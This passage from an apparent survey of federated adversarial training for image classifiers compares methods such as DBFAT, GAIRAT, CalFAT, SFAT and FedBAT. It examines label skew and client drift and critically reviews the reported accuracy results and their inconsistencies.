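Some of the low accuracy came from the small network in these tests. With five clients and the same uneven distribution of labels, a larger network, VGG-8, raised clean accuracy to 62.21% and robust accuracy to 34.89%. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust models need more capacity.

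### Does label skew bias the clients' models?

Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to label skew. Suppose a blurry photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. If cats make up 85% of client A's photographs and 15% of client B's, the best estimate of the probability that this one shows a cat is 85% for A and 15% for B. Each estimate is correct for that client's own data, but the photograph falls on opposite sides of the two models' decision boundaries.

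They proved that the clients' correct class probabilities must differ whenever their class proportions do, even if each class looks the same on every client. They also proved that the differences between local models do not disappear as clients collect more data. The second proof assumes that each client's correct probabilities correspond to one particular set of parameters. In a neural network, many sets of parameters can produce the same predictions, so the proof is more convincing for differences in the local models' predictions than for differences in their parameters.

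Neither proof involves adversarial examples. Label skew would bias ordinary training in the same way, so the proofs explain why local models differ but not why label skew harms adversarial training more than ordinary training.

The bias can be extreme. Chen and colleagues gave five clients the same well-trained model and had each train it with FedGAIRAT for one pass through its own data. The first client's model then correctly classified 96.56% of the images in one class and none in six of the other nine. Its average clean accuracy across the ten classes was 18.82%. They did not run the same test with ordinary training, so the results do not show how much adversarial training adds to the bias.

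Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on adversarial examples pushes a client's decision boundary much further towards its rare classes than ordinary training would. They reason that adversarial examples take longer to fit than ordinary ones, and that a client with few images of dogs can make only a few adversarial images of dogs. Their direct evidence comes from one randomly chosen client, which is too few to establish a general rule. That client's accuracy was lower for rarer classes, both on clean images and under attack.

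Reducing label skew helps. In Dang and colleagues' tests with ten clients, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 66.23% clean accuracy on IID data but only 10.97% when each client held a single class, barely better than guessing. When every client also received some shared images from all ten classes, accuracy rose to 67.42%. The improvement suggests that label skew contributed to the low accuracy, though the shared images also gave each client more data.

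Their robust accuracies are harder to interpret. They added random noise to the test images, and the ten-client IID model scored higher under PGD (77%) than on clean images. Fixing the problem by sharing data also defeats much of the purpose of federated learning.

### Do local adversarial examples push clients further apart?

*Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a cause specific to adversarial training. Each client makes its adversarial examples by attacking its own model, which already reflects the client's unusual data. The examples therefore differ between clients even more than the original images do, and training on them could push the models further apart.

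Client drift can be measured as the distance between a client's parameters and the average of all clients' parameters. In one test on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, five clients trained on adversarial examples with bounds from 1/255 to 4/255. Drift increased with the strength of the attack, and the trend was similar on CIFAR-10.

Stronger attacks during training also made robust accuracy fall further after its peak. The table shows the difference between the best and final robust accuracy, measured with the same test attack for every model on a given dataset.

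| Dataset | Bound during training | Fall from best to final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6.33 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 11.16 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 13.06 points |
| SVHN | 1/255 | 4.65 points |
| SVHN | 2/255 | 5.63 points |
| SVHN | 4/255 | 6.43 points |

Drift and the loss of robustness therefore rise together, but this does not prove that one causes the other. Stronger adversarial examples raise the training loss, which can make every client's update larger. The distance between models could then grow even if the directions of the updates differed no more than before.

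Overfitting is another possible explanation. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that centrally trained models can also lose robust accuracy late in adversarial training. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, federated models declined more than a central one, but each client had only part of the data and, on CIFAR-10, went through it ten times per round. Overfitting to these smaller datasets could have caused some of the decline.

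Zhu and colleagues present the causal link as a discovery in their abstract, but call it a conjecture in the body of the paper. Their remedy gives more weight to clients with a low adversarial loss. It reduced drift and raised robust accuracy, as the conjecture predicts. *RobQFL* (2025), a study of federated learning with quantum models, found that more adversarial training helped on IID data, but that the gains disappeared or reversed on non-IID data. It suggests a related explanation, that the clients' gradients may have cancelled out.

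If drift is an important cause, SCAFFOLD should help, since it corrects each client's direction during local training. The results are mixed:

- In Zhu and colleagues' non-IID CIFAR-10 tests, replacing FedAvg with SCAFFOLD raised clean accuracy from 58.13% to 61.44% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.17% to 31.03%.
- In Chen and colleagues' tests, it raised clean accuracy from 46.96% to 49.52% and robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.74% to 27.46%, but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.47% to 20.27%.
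- In Zhang and colleagues' survey, it lowered the clean accuracy of PGD training on non-IID data from 46.84% to 42.44% and barely changed robust accuracy.

Differences in participation may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used five clients, which all took part in every round, and Zhu and colleagues also used five in their main CIFAR-10 tests. Zhang and colleagues usually sampled 10 of 100 clients each round, so a client's stored correction is typically about ten rounds old when the client trains again.

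## How does decision-boundary-based federated adversarial training work, and how good is its evidence?

DBFAT changes each client's loss but keeps FedAvg's averaging. Zhang and colleagues wanted to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, especially on non-IID data, without reducing robustness. They extended PGD training by giving more weight to examples near the decision boundary and adding a penalty when the client model's outputs differ from the global model's.

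### One round of DBFAT

1. The server sends the global model to the clients it has selected. Each client keeps one copy fixed and trains another.
2. For each example in a batch, the client runs PGD against the model it is training. It records d, the number of steps PGD takes before the model misclassifies the altered input.
3. The client gives example i the weight ρᵢ = 1 − dᵢ/Σd, where the sum covers the whole batch. An example that PGD can fool quickly has a small d and so a large weight.
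4. The client runs the fixed copy on the original inputs and uses its outputs in the loss below.
5. After five passes through its data, the client returns its parameters. The server averages them as usual.

The loss for one example is

ρ · CE(f(x_adv), y) + β · KL(f(x_adv) ‖ f_glo(x))

Here f is the model the client is training and f_glo is the fixed copy of the global model. CE and KL are the cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier table of losses, and β weights the second term.

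Zhang and colleagues chose five passes per round after a test in which each client had 500 CIFAR-10 images from five classes. Training was slow with two passes. It was also slow with 20, which they attribute to clients overfitting their own data.

Both additions have little overhead. PGD training runs the attack anyway, so counting steps only requires checking the model's prediction after each one. The fixed copy takes up memory and adds one calculation per example, but clients send nothing extra.

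### What the two parts are for

A client may have only a few hundred images, and it can learn more from some than from others. More training on an image far from the decision boundary achieves little, because no small change to the image will fool the model. Images close to the boundary are easy to push across, so training on them moves the boundary in the places an attacker would target. The weights are meant to focus the client's training on these images.

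The second term is a variation on TRADES, which keeps a model's predictions for the original and altered images similar. Because a client's own prediction for the original image may be biased by label skew, DBFAT instead compares the client's prediction for the altered image with the global model's prediction for the original, which reflects many clients' data.

Suppose a client with mostly cat photographs is training on one of its few dogs. The global model gives the original photograph an 80% probability of being a dog, but the client's model gives the altered version only 30%. The cross-entropy is 1.20 and the divergence is 0.58. With a weight of 0.95 and β = 1.5, the loss is 0.95 × 1.20 + 1.5 × 0.58 ≈ 2.02. The divergence would be zero if the client's model also gave 80%, but 0.09 if it gave 95%, so the divergence term also discourages the client's model from becoming much more confident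 than the global model.

This only helps if the global model is right. Zhang and colleagues assume it has the best boundary for unaltered images, but in their non-IID CIFAR-10 test the final model misclassified nearly half of them. If the global model gives a training image the wrong class, the second term trains the client to repeat that mistake while the first trains it to predict the correct label. Such conflicts are probably most common in early rounds, when the global model has learned little.

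### The weights are almost equal

In a batch of four examples with d = 1, 3, 6 and 10, the sum is 20 and the weights are 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50. The example nearest the boundary counts almost twice as much as the furthest.

Real batches are larger, which makes the weights more similar. With 64 examples that take five steps on average, the sum is 320. An example with d = 1 gets a weight of 1 − 1/320 ≈ 0.997, and one with d = 10 gets 1 − 10/320 ≈ 0.969. The largest weight is only 3% above the smallest, so the client's training is almost the same as ordinary PGD training plus the divergence term. Even with a batch of 10, the weights would range only from 0.80 to 0.98.

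Dividing the weights by their average would not help, because it leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The formula itself would have to be different. Zhang and colleagues print no normalisation. They refer readers to a supplement for the training procedure, but the paper's AAAI conference page lists neither a supplement nor code. Their program may have computed the weights differently.

There is also a discrepancy about where the weight goes. In the table of losses it multiplies the cross-entropy, as in the formula above. In the equation that defines the method, it multiplies the model's raw outputs before the cross-entropy:

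CE(ρ · f(x_adv), y) + β · KL(f(x_adv) ‖ f_glo(x))

These are different losses. Suppose there are two classes, and after the attack the raw output for the correct class is still 2 higher than the other class's. The example is far from the boundary and has a weight of 0.5. The unweighted cross-entropy is 0.127, and its gradient with respect to the gap between the outputs has magnitude 0.119.

| Position of the weight | Loss | Size of the gradient |
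|---|---|---|
| No weight | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Outside the cross-entropy | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| Inside, on the raw outputs | 0.313 | 0.134 |

Placing the weight outside the cross-entropy halves the example's influence, as intended. Placing it inside makes the model look less confident than it is, which raises the example's influence by 13%. The second version can therefore give more attention to safe examples, the opposite of the stated purpose. The two versions are nearly the same when all the weights are close to 1, so the discrepancy matters only if the real weights differed more than the printed formula implies.

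### GAIRAT, the earlier centralised method

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) had already introduced weighting by distance from the decision boundary for centralized training. Its method, GAIRAT, is based on the observation that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example. ResNet-18, a common image network, can fit ordinary CIFAR-10 images completely, but its error on adversarial ones is still far from zero after 100 passes through the data. As training continues, more images become safe from attack, and this large majority may influence learning more than the few that are still vulnerable.

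GAIRAT uses the same step count as DBFAT, here called κ, but turns it into a weight with a much steeper function:

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

K is the maximum number of PGD steps, usually 10, and λ shifts the point at which the weights fall. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so w always lies between 0 and 1. GAIRAT then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the batch. With λ = −1, the four examples from before get very different treatment under the two methods:

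| Steps needed | DBFAT weight | Share of the batch's total | GAIRAT weight | Share of the batch's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 31.7% | 0.998 | 52.6% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 28.3% | 0.881 | 46.4% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 23.3% | 0.018 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 16.7% | 0.000006 | Under 0.001% |

GAIRAT almost ignores images that withstand six or more steps. It also gives every example the same weight for the first part of training, because distance to the boundary means little until the model has learned where the boundary should be. Zhang and colleagues describe no such initial period for DBFAT.

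In its first results, GAIRAT raised the robust accuracy of a large network, Wide ResNet-32-10, on CIFAR-10 from 51.96% to 57.81% under a 20-step PGD attack. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.92% to 85.75%. These are medians over five runs, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

### What stronger attacks showed

Most of that gain disappeared when other researchers used different attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed PGD only by multiplying the model's raw outputs by 10 before computing the attack's loss. GAIRAT's robust accuracy at the end of training fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change made the attack weaker against a model from ordinary PGD training.

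Multiplying the outputs can give the attack a better direction without changing which class the model predicts. Suppose a model's raw outputs are 0.3 for the correct class and 0.2 and 0 for two wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of 38%, 34% and 28%. PGD pushes the image towards each wrong class in proportion to its probability, so it pushes almost equally towards both. After multiplication by 10, the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%, and PGD pushes mainly towards the more probable wrong class. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that GAIRAT had hidden useful gradients from ordinary PGD, which is called gradient masking. Running PGD for 200 steps instead of 20 hardly lowered the robust accuracy, so the weakness was easy to miss.

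Three later papers tested GAIRAT with AutoAttack: *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023). All three research teams proposed rival methods, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in GAIRAT, but their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are very similar.

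| Test | PGD attack: PGD training | PGD attack: GAIRAT | AutoAttack: PGD training | AutoAttack: GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 51.16% | 56.29% | 48.57% | 32.57% |
| Wang and colleagues | 48.91% | 54.81% | 44.90% | 33.35% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | 51.58% | 54.91% | 47.92% | 32.89% |

GAIRAT was three to six points more accurate than PGD training under the PGD attack, but 12 to 16 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gap was smaller with larger networks. With Wide ResNet-32-10, Wang and colleagues measured 40.30% for GAIRAT and 48.46% for PGD training. GAIRAT was also worse under AutoAttack on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the three other datasets that Fakorede and colleagues tried.

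A comparison with a black-box attack supports gradient masking as the explanation. An attacker who knows the model's parameters should do at least as much damage as one who can only submit inputs. In Fakorede and colleagues' tests with a large network, PGD did more damage than Square, a black-box attack, when the network was trained with PGD: accuracy was 54.45% under a 100-step PGD attack and 60.12% under Square. When the network was trained with GAIRAT, Square did more damage, with accuracy of 57.09% under PGD and 51.97% under Square.

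The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that training on PGD examples does not protect equally well against all attacks. Chen and colleagues' results for FedGAIRAT, the federated version, show the same reversal on a smaller scale.

### Why weighting by distance went wrong

One cause is how heavily GAIRAT weights vulnerable examples. Gao and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2, so the model learned little from most of its data. Which images count as vulnerable also depends on the attack. They found that the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD differed from the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW, an attack that tries to raise one wrong class above the correct one. Images that are safe from the training attack, and so get almost no weight, may be vulnerable to another attack.

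The step count is also a crude measure of distance to the decision boundary. In an example from Wang and colleagues, PGD got stuck and failed to fool the model in 50 steps, which would make the image look very safe, but a version of PGD with momentum and adjustable steps succeeded on its 15th step. An image that barely survives all ten steps also gets the same count as one that is far from the boundary.

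DBFAT has the same measurement problem. In its CIFAR-10 tests, PGD changes each colour value by 0.007 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to a total of 0.031. A value that keeps moving in one direction reaches that limit on the fifth step. Later steps can only rearrange the change within the limit, so an image that needs ten steps is not twice as far from the boundary as one that needs five.

Weighting can still work if it is less extreme. Wang and colleagues based the weights on the gap between the model's probability for the correct class and its highest probability for a wrong one, instead of on the step count. This slightly lowered the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, from 44.90% to 44.22%, but raised that of TRADES from 48.10% to 50.60%. Fakorede and colleagues' weights also helped TRADES more, with a gain of 2.7 points compared with 0.3 for PGD training.

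The weighted versions of TRADES may have worked better because they keep a full-weight term for every original image. DBFAT's divergence term also gives every example full weight, so these results give some support to its overall design. But the results come from centralized training, and both papers used weights that varied far more than the printed DBFAT formula allows.

DBFAT shows no sign of GAIRAT's weakness. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 24.47% under 20-step PGD, only slightly lower under AutoAttack (22.46%), and highest under the black-box Square attack (31.57%), as expected. This is consistent with the near-equal weights, since a client that weights its examples almost equally cannot neglect most of them.

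### DBFAT's results

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on six image datasets, with 10 of 100 honest clients taking part in each round. They used both IID and non-IID versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only non-IID versions of CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-12, a 12-class subset of ImageNet. To make the non-IID versions, they mostly gave each client a fixed number of classes for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and used a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

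The limit on changes to an image was 0.3 for MNIST, 32/255 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.031, or about 8/255, for the rest. All the rival defences in the main comparison used FedAvg. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | IID: clean | IID: AutoAttack | Non-IID: clean | Non-IID: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.80% | 1.23% | 61.10% | 1.28% |
| PGD training | 58.75% | 22.09% | 15.27% | 8.63% |
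| ALP | 63.23% | 23.97% | 32.91% | 15.83% |
| TRADES | 68.58% | 20.89% | 46.30% | 17.85% |
| AVMixup | 70.28% | 22.25% | 48.23% | 19.43% |
| DBFAT | 72.21% | 24.25% | 52.24% | 21.20% |

On non-IID data, DBFAT beat AVMixup, the next-best defence, by four points in clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary images) and 1.8 points under AutoAttack. On IID data, its main benefit was clean accuracy, which was nine points higher than ALP's, while its lead over ALP under AutoAttack was only 0.28 points. DBFAT's clean accuracy was still lower than that of ordinary training, by 6.6 points on IID data and 8.9 points on non-IID data.

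The leads on the other non-IID datasets vary widely. Each column compares the method with the best other defence on that measure.

| Non-IID dataset | DBFAT: clean | Lead: clean | DBFAT: AutoAttack | Lead: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.95% | 0.03 points | 44.32% | 0.57 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.19% | 0.85 | 53.91% | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.31% | 1.67 | 22.46% | 3.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.24% | 0.43 | 13.96% | 0.70 |
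| ImageNet-12 | 61.38% | 1.75 | 22.08% | 0.16 |

Zhang and colleagues do not report repeated runs or any measure of variation. In Wang and colleagues' central tests, the standard deviation over five runs was between 0.05 and 0.82 points under AutoAttack. Federated results probably vary more, because they also depend on how the data is split and which clients the server selects. A lead of 0.16 or 0.28 points could easily be due to chance.

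Together, the leads are harder to attribute to chance. DBFAT had the highest clean and AutoAttack accuracy of the five defences in all nine combinations of dataset and split. If the five defences were equally good, the probability that a particular one would have the best clean accuracy in all nine would be about one in two million. Across all the attacks, another defence beat DBFAT only once, when TRADES led by 0.06 points under FGSM on IID CIFAR-10.

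Unequal tuning is a more plausible alternative. Zhang and colleagues chose a separate β for each dataset, apparently by comparing results on the test images. ALP and TRADES also have a β, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they set it. If they tuned only their own method, it would have had an advantage in every comparison.

### What happens without each part?

Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured the average robust accuracy over four attacks.

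| Version | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | Fashion-MNIST: clean | Fashion-MNIST: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DBFAT | 52.16% | 27.80% | 75.89% | 59.63% |
| Without the weights | 48.44% | 25.89% | 72.35% | 56.34% |
| Without the divergence term | 51.04% | 26.84% | 73.96% | 58.23% |

Removing the weights reduced performance more than removing the divergence term did, on both datasets and both measures. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points without the weights, compared with 1.1 without the divergence term. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weighting helps clients make better use of limited data.

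This is difficult to reconcile with the printed formula. If the weights in a typical batch differ by only 3%, removing them should change very little. The result without the divergence term is even harder to explain. That version is PGD training with those weights, yet it reached 51.04% clean accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10, while PGD training reached 15.27% in the main comparison. Weights between 0.969 and 0.997 are very unlikely to cause a 36-point difference.

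A more plausible baseline is PGD training in the survey of training losses described earlier, which had 46.84% clean accuracy on non-IID data, though Zhang and colleagues do not name the dataset. Compared with that baseline, the weights would have added almost no robustness and about four points of clean accuracy, which is still a lot for weights that are nearly equal.

The differences may arise because the program used small batches or a different formula, or because the ablation used different settings from the main comparison. Random variation between runs could also account for part of them. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the code, so the ablation is weak evidence that weighting by distance from the boundary makes DBFAT work.

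### How sensitive is DBFAT to β?

A larger β gives more weight to agreement with the global model. Zhang and colleagues expected this to improve clean accuracy but possibly reduce robustness, and they tested five values of β on two datasets. Robust accuracy is again an average over four attacks.

| β | MNIST: clean | MNIST: robust | Fashion-MNIST: clean | Fashion-MNIST: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
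| 0.5 | 96.57% | 44.09% | 61.02% | 45.28% |
| 1 | 97.32% | 47.35% | 65.43% | 42.33% |
| 1.5 | 98.46% | 53.22% | 74.93% | 44.08% |
| 2 | 98.14% | 34.24% | 75.59% | 47.83% |
| 4 | 98.30% | 26.64% | 81.73% | 37.36% |

They chose a β of 1.5 for MNIST and 2 for Fashion-MNIST. Clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rises steadily with β, and the highest β gives the lowest robust accuracy on both datasets, which fits the expected trade-off. But robust accuracy can be very sensitive to β. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 on MNIST lowered robust accuracy by 19 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. A real federated system would have to find a suitable value without a central set of test images, and a value that works for one dataset may be poor for another.

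The Fashion-MNIST results also conflict with the ablation. Without the divergence term (equivalent to β = 0), clean accuracy was 73.96% and robust accuracy was 58.23%. With β = 0.5, they were 61.02% and 45.28%. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 would therefore reduce both by about 13 points, and clean accuracy would not recover until β reached 1.5. At the chosen value of 2, the two tests give almost the same clean accuracy, but their robust accuracy differs by 11.8 points (59.63% and 47.83%). Either the tests used different settings or one set of results is wrong.

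### Other inconsistencies in the results

Some of the remaining problems affect only individual numbers. Zhang and colleagues' table gives an impossible accuracy of −1.40% for ordinary training on non-IID Fashion-MNIST under AutoAttack. The minus sign is probably a misprint, and it does not affect the comparison between defences. On the same data, TRADES scored 39.61% under AutoAttack but only 31.80% under CW. This could happen because AutoAttack does not include CW, but AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. In the central tests by Gao, Wang, Fakorede and their colleagues, no model scored higher under AutoAttack than under CW.

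The low figures for PGD training on non-IID CIFAR-10 matter more because they make the rival methods look weak. PGD training reached 15.27% clean accuracy there but 39.32% on non-IID CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and should be much harder. In Fakorede and colleagues' central tests, it reached 84.12% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 59.60% on CIFAR-100. Either the CIFAR-10 split was exceptionally difficult or that training run failed.

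DBFAT's advantage may therefore depend on the split. On non-IID data, AVMixup with FedAvg scored nine points higher on clean accuracy and 0.8 points higher on robust accuracy in the survey than DBFAT did in the CIFAR-10 ablation. The survey probably used CIFAR-10 too, with a milder non-IID split. It did not include DBFAT, so we can't tell whether DBFAT would still have led. MMA's survey results also beat DBFAT's ablation results on both measures, but the main comparison leaves out both MMA and GAIRAT, the closest earlier method.

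The robust accuracies in the ablation do not match the main comparison either. In the main comparison, DBFAT's accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 ranged from 21.20% to 27.03% under the five attacks. Any average of those values is below the ablation's 27.80%, although clean accuracy was almost the same in the two tests. The difference between the average and the ablation's figure is small, but larger than the 1.0 point that the divergence term added to robust accuracy in the ablation.

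DBFAT could also worsen the effects of a malicious client, which tests with only honest clients cannot reveal. Honest clients use the global model as a reference for their own training, so a global model corrupted by an attacker would also pull their next updates towards its wrong answers.

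## How do later and rival methods compare with DBFAT?

Like DBFAT, GEAR and CalFAT change the client's loss to improve federated adversarial training on non-IID data. Other methods change how the server averages, take adversarial examples from other clients or start from a pre-trained model. In 14 later comparisons by another research group, DBFAT usually had higher clean accuracy than plain PGD training but was more robust in only half of them.

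### Changing the client's loss

*GEAR* (2022), a workshop paper from the year before DBFAT, gives rare classes a larger margin. The margin is how far the raw output for the correct class must exceed the others before the loss becomes small. Suppose a client has mostly cat photographs, and its loss requires a lead of 0.5 for cats but 2 for dogs. If the output for "dog" leads by only 1 on a dog photograph, the loss stays high, and training moves the decision boundary further from the dogs. A second term in the loss keeps the boundary smooth.

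On SVHN, GEAR's clean accuracy was 20.17 points higher than that of the best rival, TRADES with federated training. Its robust accuracy was 10.73 points higher under FGSM, but the gain could be much smaller under AutoAttack. GEAR changes only the local loss, so clients should not need to send anything extra.

**CalFAT.** Chen and colleagues correct for label skew by adding a number to each raw output during training:

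CE(f(x_adv) + log π, y)

For each class, π is the share of the client's images in that class, plus a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In the earlier blurry-photograph example, the best estimate for "cat" was 85% on client A's data and 15% on client B's. With CalFAT, both clients' models can give the two classes equal raw outputs. For A, adding log 0.85 to the output for "cat" and log 0.15 to the output for the other class produces probabilities of 85% and 15%. For B, the two values are swapped. The correction is not part of the model that the server averages, so the clients' different class shares no longer push the boundary in opposite directions.

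The correction also helps with classes missing from a client's data. Under ordinary cross-entropy, each cat photograph lowers the model's outputs for every other class, including the missing ones. Under the correction, a missing class has a π close to zero, so the photograph hardly changes the output for that class.

Chen and colleagues proved that the clients' models become identical as their datasets grow, if examples of each class follow the same distribution at every client and one set of parameters describes all the clients' data. The overhead is negligible because each client only has to count its labels.

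CalFAT was tested with five clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Each lead in the table is its margin over the best of six other defences on that measure. The six did not include DBFAT.

| Dataset | CalFAT: clean | Lead: clean | CalFAT: AutoAttack | Lead: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.69% | 11.34 points | 22.91% | 0.44 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.57% | 9.65 | 11.49% | 0.62 |
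| SVHN | 84.15% | 25.74 | 32.57% | 0.94 |
| ImageNet subset | 49.89% | 15.64 | 12.30% | 0.32 |

CalFAT mainly improves clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it led by 3.9 points under a 20-step PGD attack, but most of that lead disappeared under AutoAttack.

### Changing the server's average

To reduce the client drift that they attribute to adversarial examples, Zhu and colleagues proposed Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT), which gives less weight to clients with a high adversarial loss:

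1. The server ranks the clients by (nₖ/n)·Lₖ, where nₖ/n is client k's share of the data and Lₖ is its average loss on adversarial examples.
2. It multiplies the weights of the K̂ lowest-ranked clients by 1 + α and the weights of the others by 1 − α. K̂ is at most half the number of clients, and α is at least 0 and below 1.

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data have losses of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5, which average 1.6. With K̂ = 1 and α = 0.2, the objective becomes

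(1.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (1.2 + 1.5 + 1.8 + 2.5)) / 5 = 1.36

If the server rescales the weights to add up to one, the first client's weight rises from 20% to 27% and each of the others falls to 18%.

The new objective is never higher than the original, because it moves weight from larger terms to smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues relax the objective on purpose, using a small α to trade some of the worst-case objective for more consistent updates. When they instead gave more weight to clients with a high loss, the differences between clients increased.

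Their convergence bound is multiplied by

1 + α · (data of the clients weighted up − data of the clients weighted down) / n

In the example, this is 1 + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.88, so the bound is 12% lower. However, the bound applies to the relaxed objective, so training may converge faster to a model that is worse for the clients given less weight. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single peak as the input changes, whereas a neural network's loss has many.

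SFAT needs little extra computation and only one additional number from each client. It could also work with DBFAT's loss, because it changes only the averaging. Its main risk, as with robust aggregation, is to unusual hospitals. A client whose images are hard to classify will tend to have a high loss, so the server will give it less influence on the model.

### Sharing perturbations or robustness

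Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training (EFAT) trains each client on perturbations from other clients as well as its own. A client with mostly cat images can then learn from perturbations that fool a model trained mostly on dogs. But clients have to exchange perturbations, or the models that produce them, which adds communication and could reveal something about their data.

FedRBN, by Hong, Wang and colleagues, is for groups in which only some clients have enough computing power for adversarial training. It uses batch normalisation, a common type of network layer that rescales the values passing through it by their mean and variance. Adversarial images change these statistics. Clients that train on adversarial images send their statistics, which are small compared with a whole model, to clients that cannot. The second group then gains some robustness without running PGD.

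In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, FedRBN's clean accuracy was 0.84 points higher than PGD training's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.14 points lower. On SVHN, it did far better than PGD training (28.35% against 13.64% under AutoAttack) but worse than CalFAT. These figures don't measure how much computation FedRBN saves, which is the reason to use it.

### Hybrid training and self-distillation

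Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation*, introduced FedBAT, which trains on both the original and the altered version of every image. It also uses distillation, which means training one model to match the outputs of another. In FedBAT, the target comes from the clients' own models. The loss is

(1 − λ) · CE(f(x), y) + λ · CE(f(x_adv), y) + ‖h(x_adv) − h̄_y‖²

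Here h is the model's features, the list of numbers that its last layer turns into an answer, and h̄_y is the average feature list for class y across all clients. A round adds three steps to federated PGD training:

1. Each client randomly crops, flips, scales or rotates its images and averages the features of the unaltered versions by class.
2. It sends these averages to the server along with its update. The server averages them across clients and sends the result back.
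3. In the next round, clients train the features of each adversarial image to be close to the average for its class.

DBFAT's target is the global model's prediction for the same image, which can be wrong. FedBAT avoids this by using an average for each class as the target, so all dog images share one target, however different the dogs look. Its server also gives every client equal weight in that average, so a client with two dog images counts as much as one with 200.

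The additional computation is small, about one more gradient calculation per image than PGD training needs. The feature averages are also small compared with the model. Qiao and colleagues consider these averages safe for privacy because they combine many images, but a client with only one image of a class would send that image's features.

Their ablation shows what each part adds. Robust accuracy is an average over six attacks.

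| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | Fashion-MNIST: clean | Fashion-MNIST: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 43.28% | 23.39% | 68.00% | 48.86% |
| With both versions of each image | 44.84% | 23.53% | 71.80% | 49.60% |
| With distillation as well | 45.98% | 24.05% | 73.40% | 53.44% |

Training on both versions mainly raised clean accuracy, and distillation accounted for most of the gain in robustness. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose by only 0.66 points in total. Qiao and colleagues gave the adversarial loss five to ten times the weight of the clean loss, depending on the dataset.

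### Learning from a pre-trained teacher

Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Adversarial Federated Learning for Robust Edge Intelligence*, give every client a copy of a large, robust model that somebody has already trained. This teacher stays fixed while the clients train a much smaller student network together. The full version of the method, PM-AFL++, has the loss

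α · L_clean + (1 − α) · L_adv + ‖f(x_adv) − f_glo(x)‖²

- L_clean measures how far the student's predictions for unaltered images are from the teacher's.
- L_adv measures how far the student's predictions for altered images are from the teacher's predictions for the originals.
- The last term compares the client's output for the altered image with the global model's output for the original. DBFAT's divergence term makes the same comparison with a different measure of distance.

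The first two terms also use blends of two images. If a blend is 20% cat photograph and 80% dog photograph, and the teacher gives the cat photograph a 90% chance of being a cat and the dog photograph a 5% chance, the student's target probability for "cat" is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%. Blending gives a client with little data more to learn from.

The loss does not include the correct labels. Clients use them only to make adversarial examples, so the student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. In the formula, α is the weight of the clean term, but the paper describes α/(1 − α) as the ratio of robustness to accuracy and finds that robustness rises with it. Either the formula or the description is probably reversed.

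The methods in the next table all use the same small student network and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Robust accuracy is again the average over six attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no teacher | 45.26% | 5.76% | 54.09% | 0.33% |
| PGD training, no teacher | 26.42% | 18.72% | 53.40% | 21.76% |
| Teacher, clean images only | 57.32% | 8.83% | 69.84% | 4.24% |
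| Teacher, clean and adversarial images | 47.12% | 23.88% | 47.48% | 23.87% |
| PM-AFL++ | 47.88% | 24.03% | 57.40% | 28.98% |

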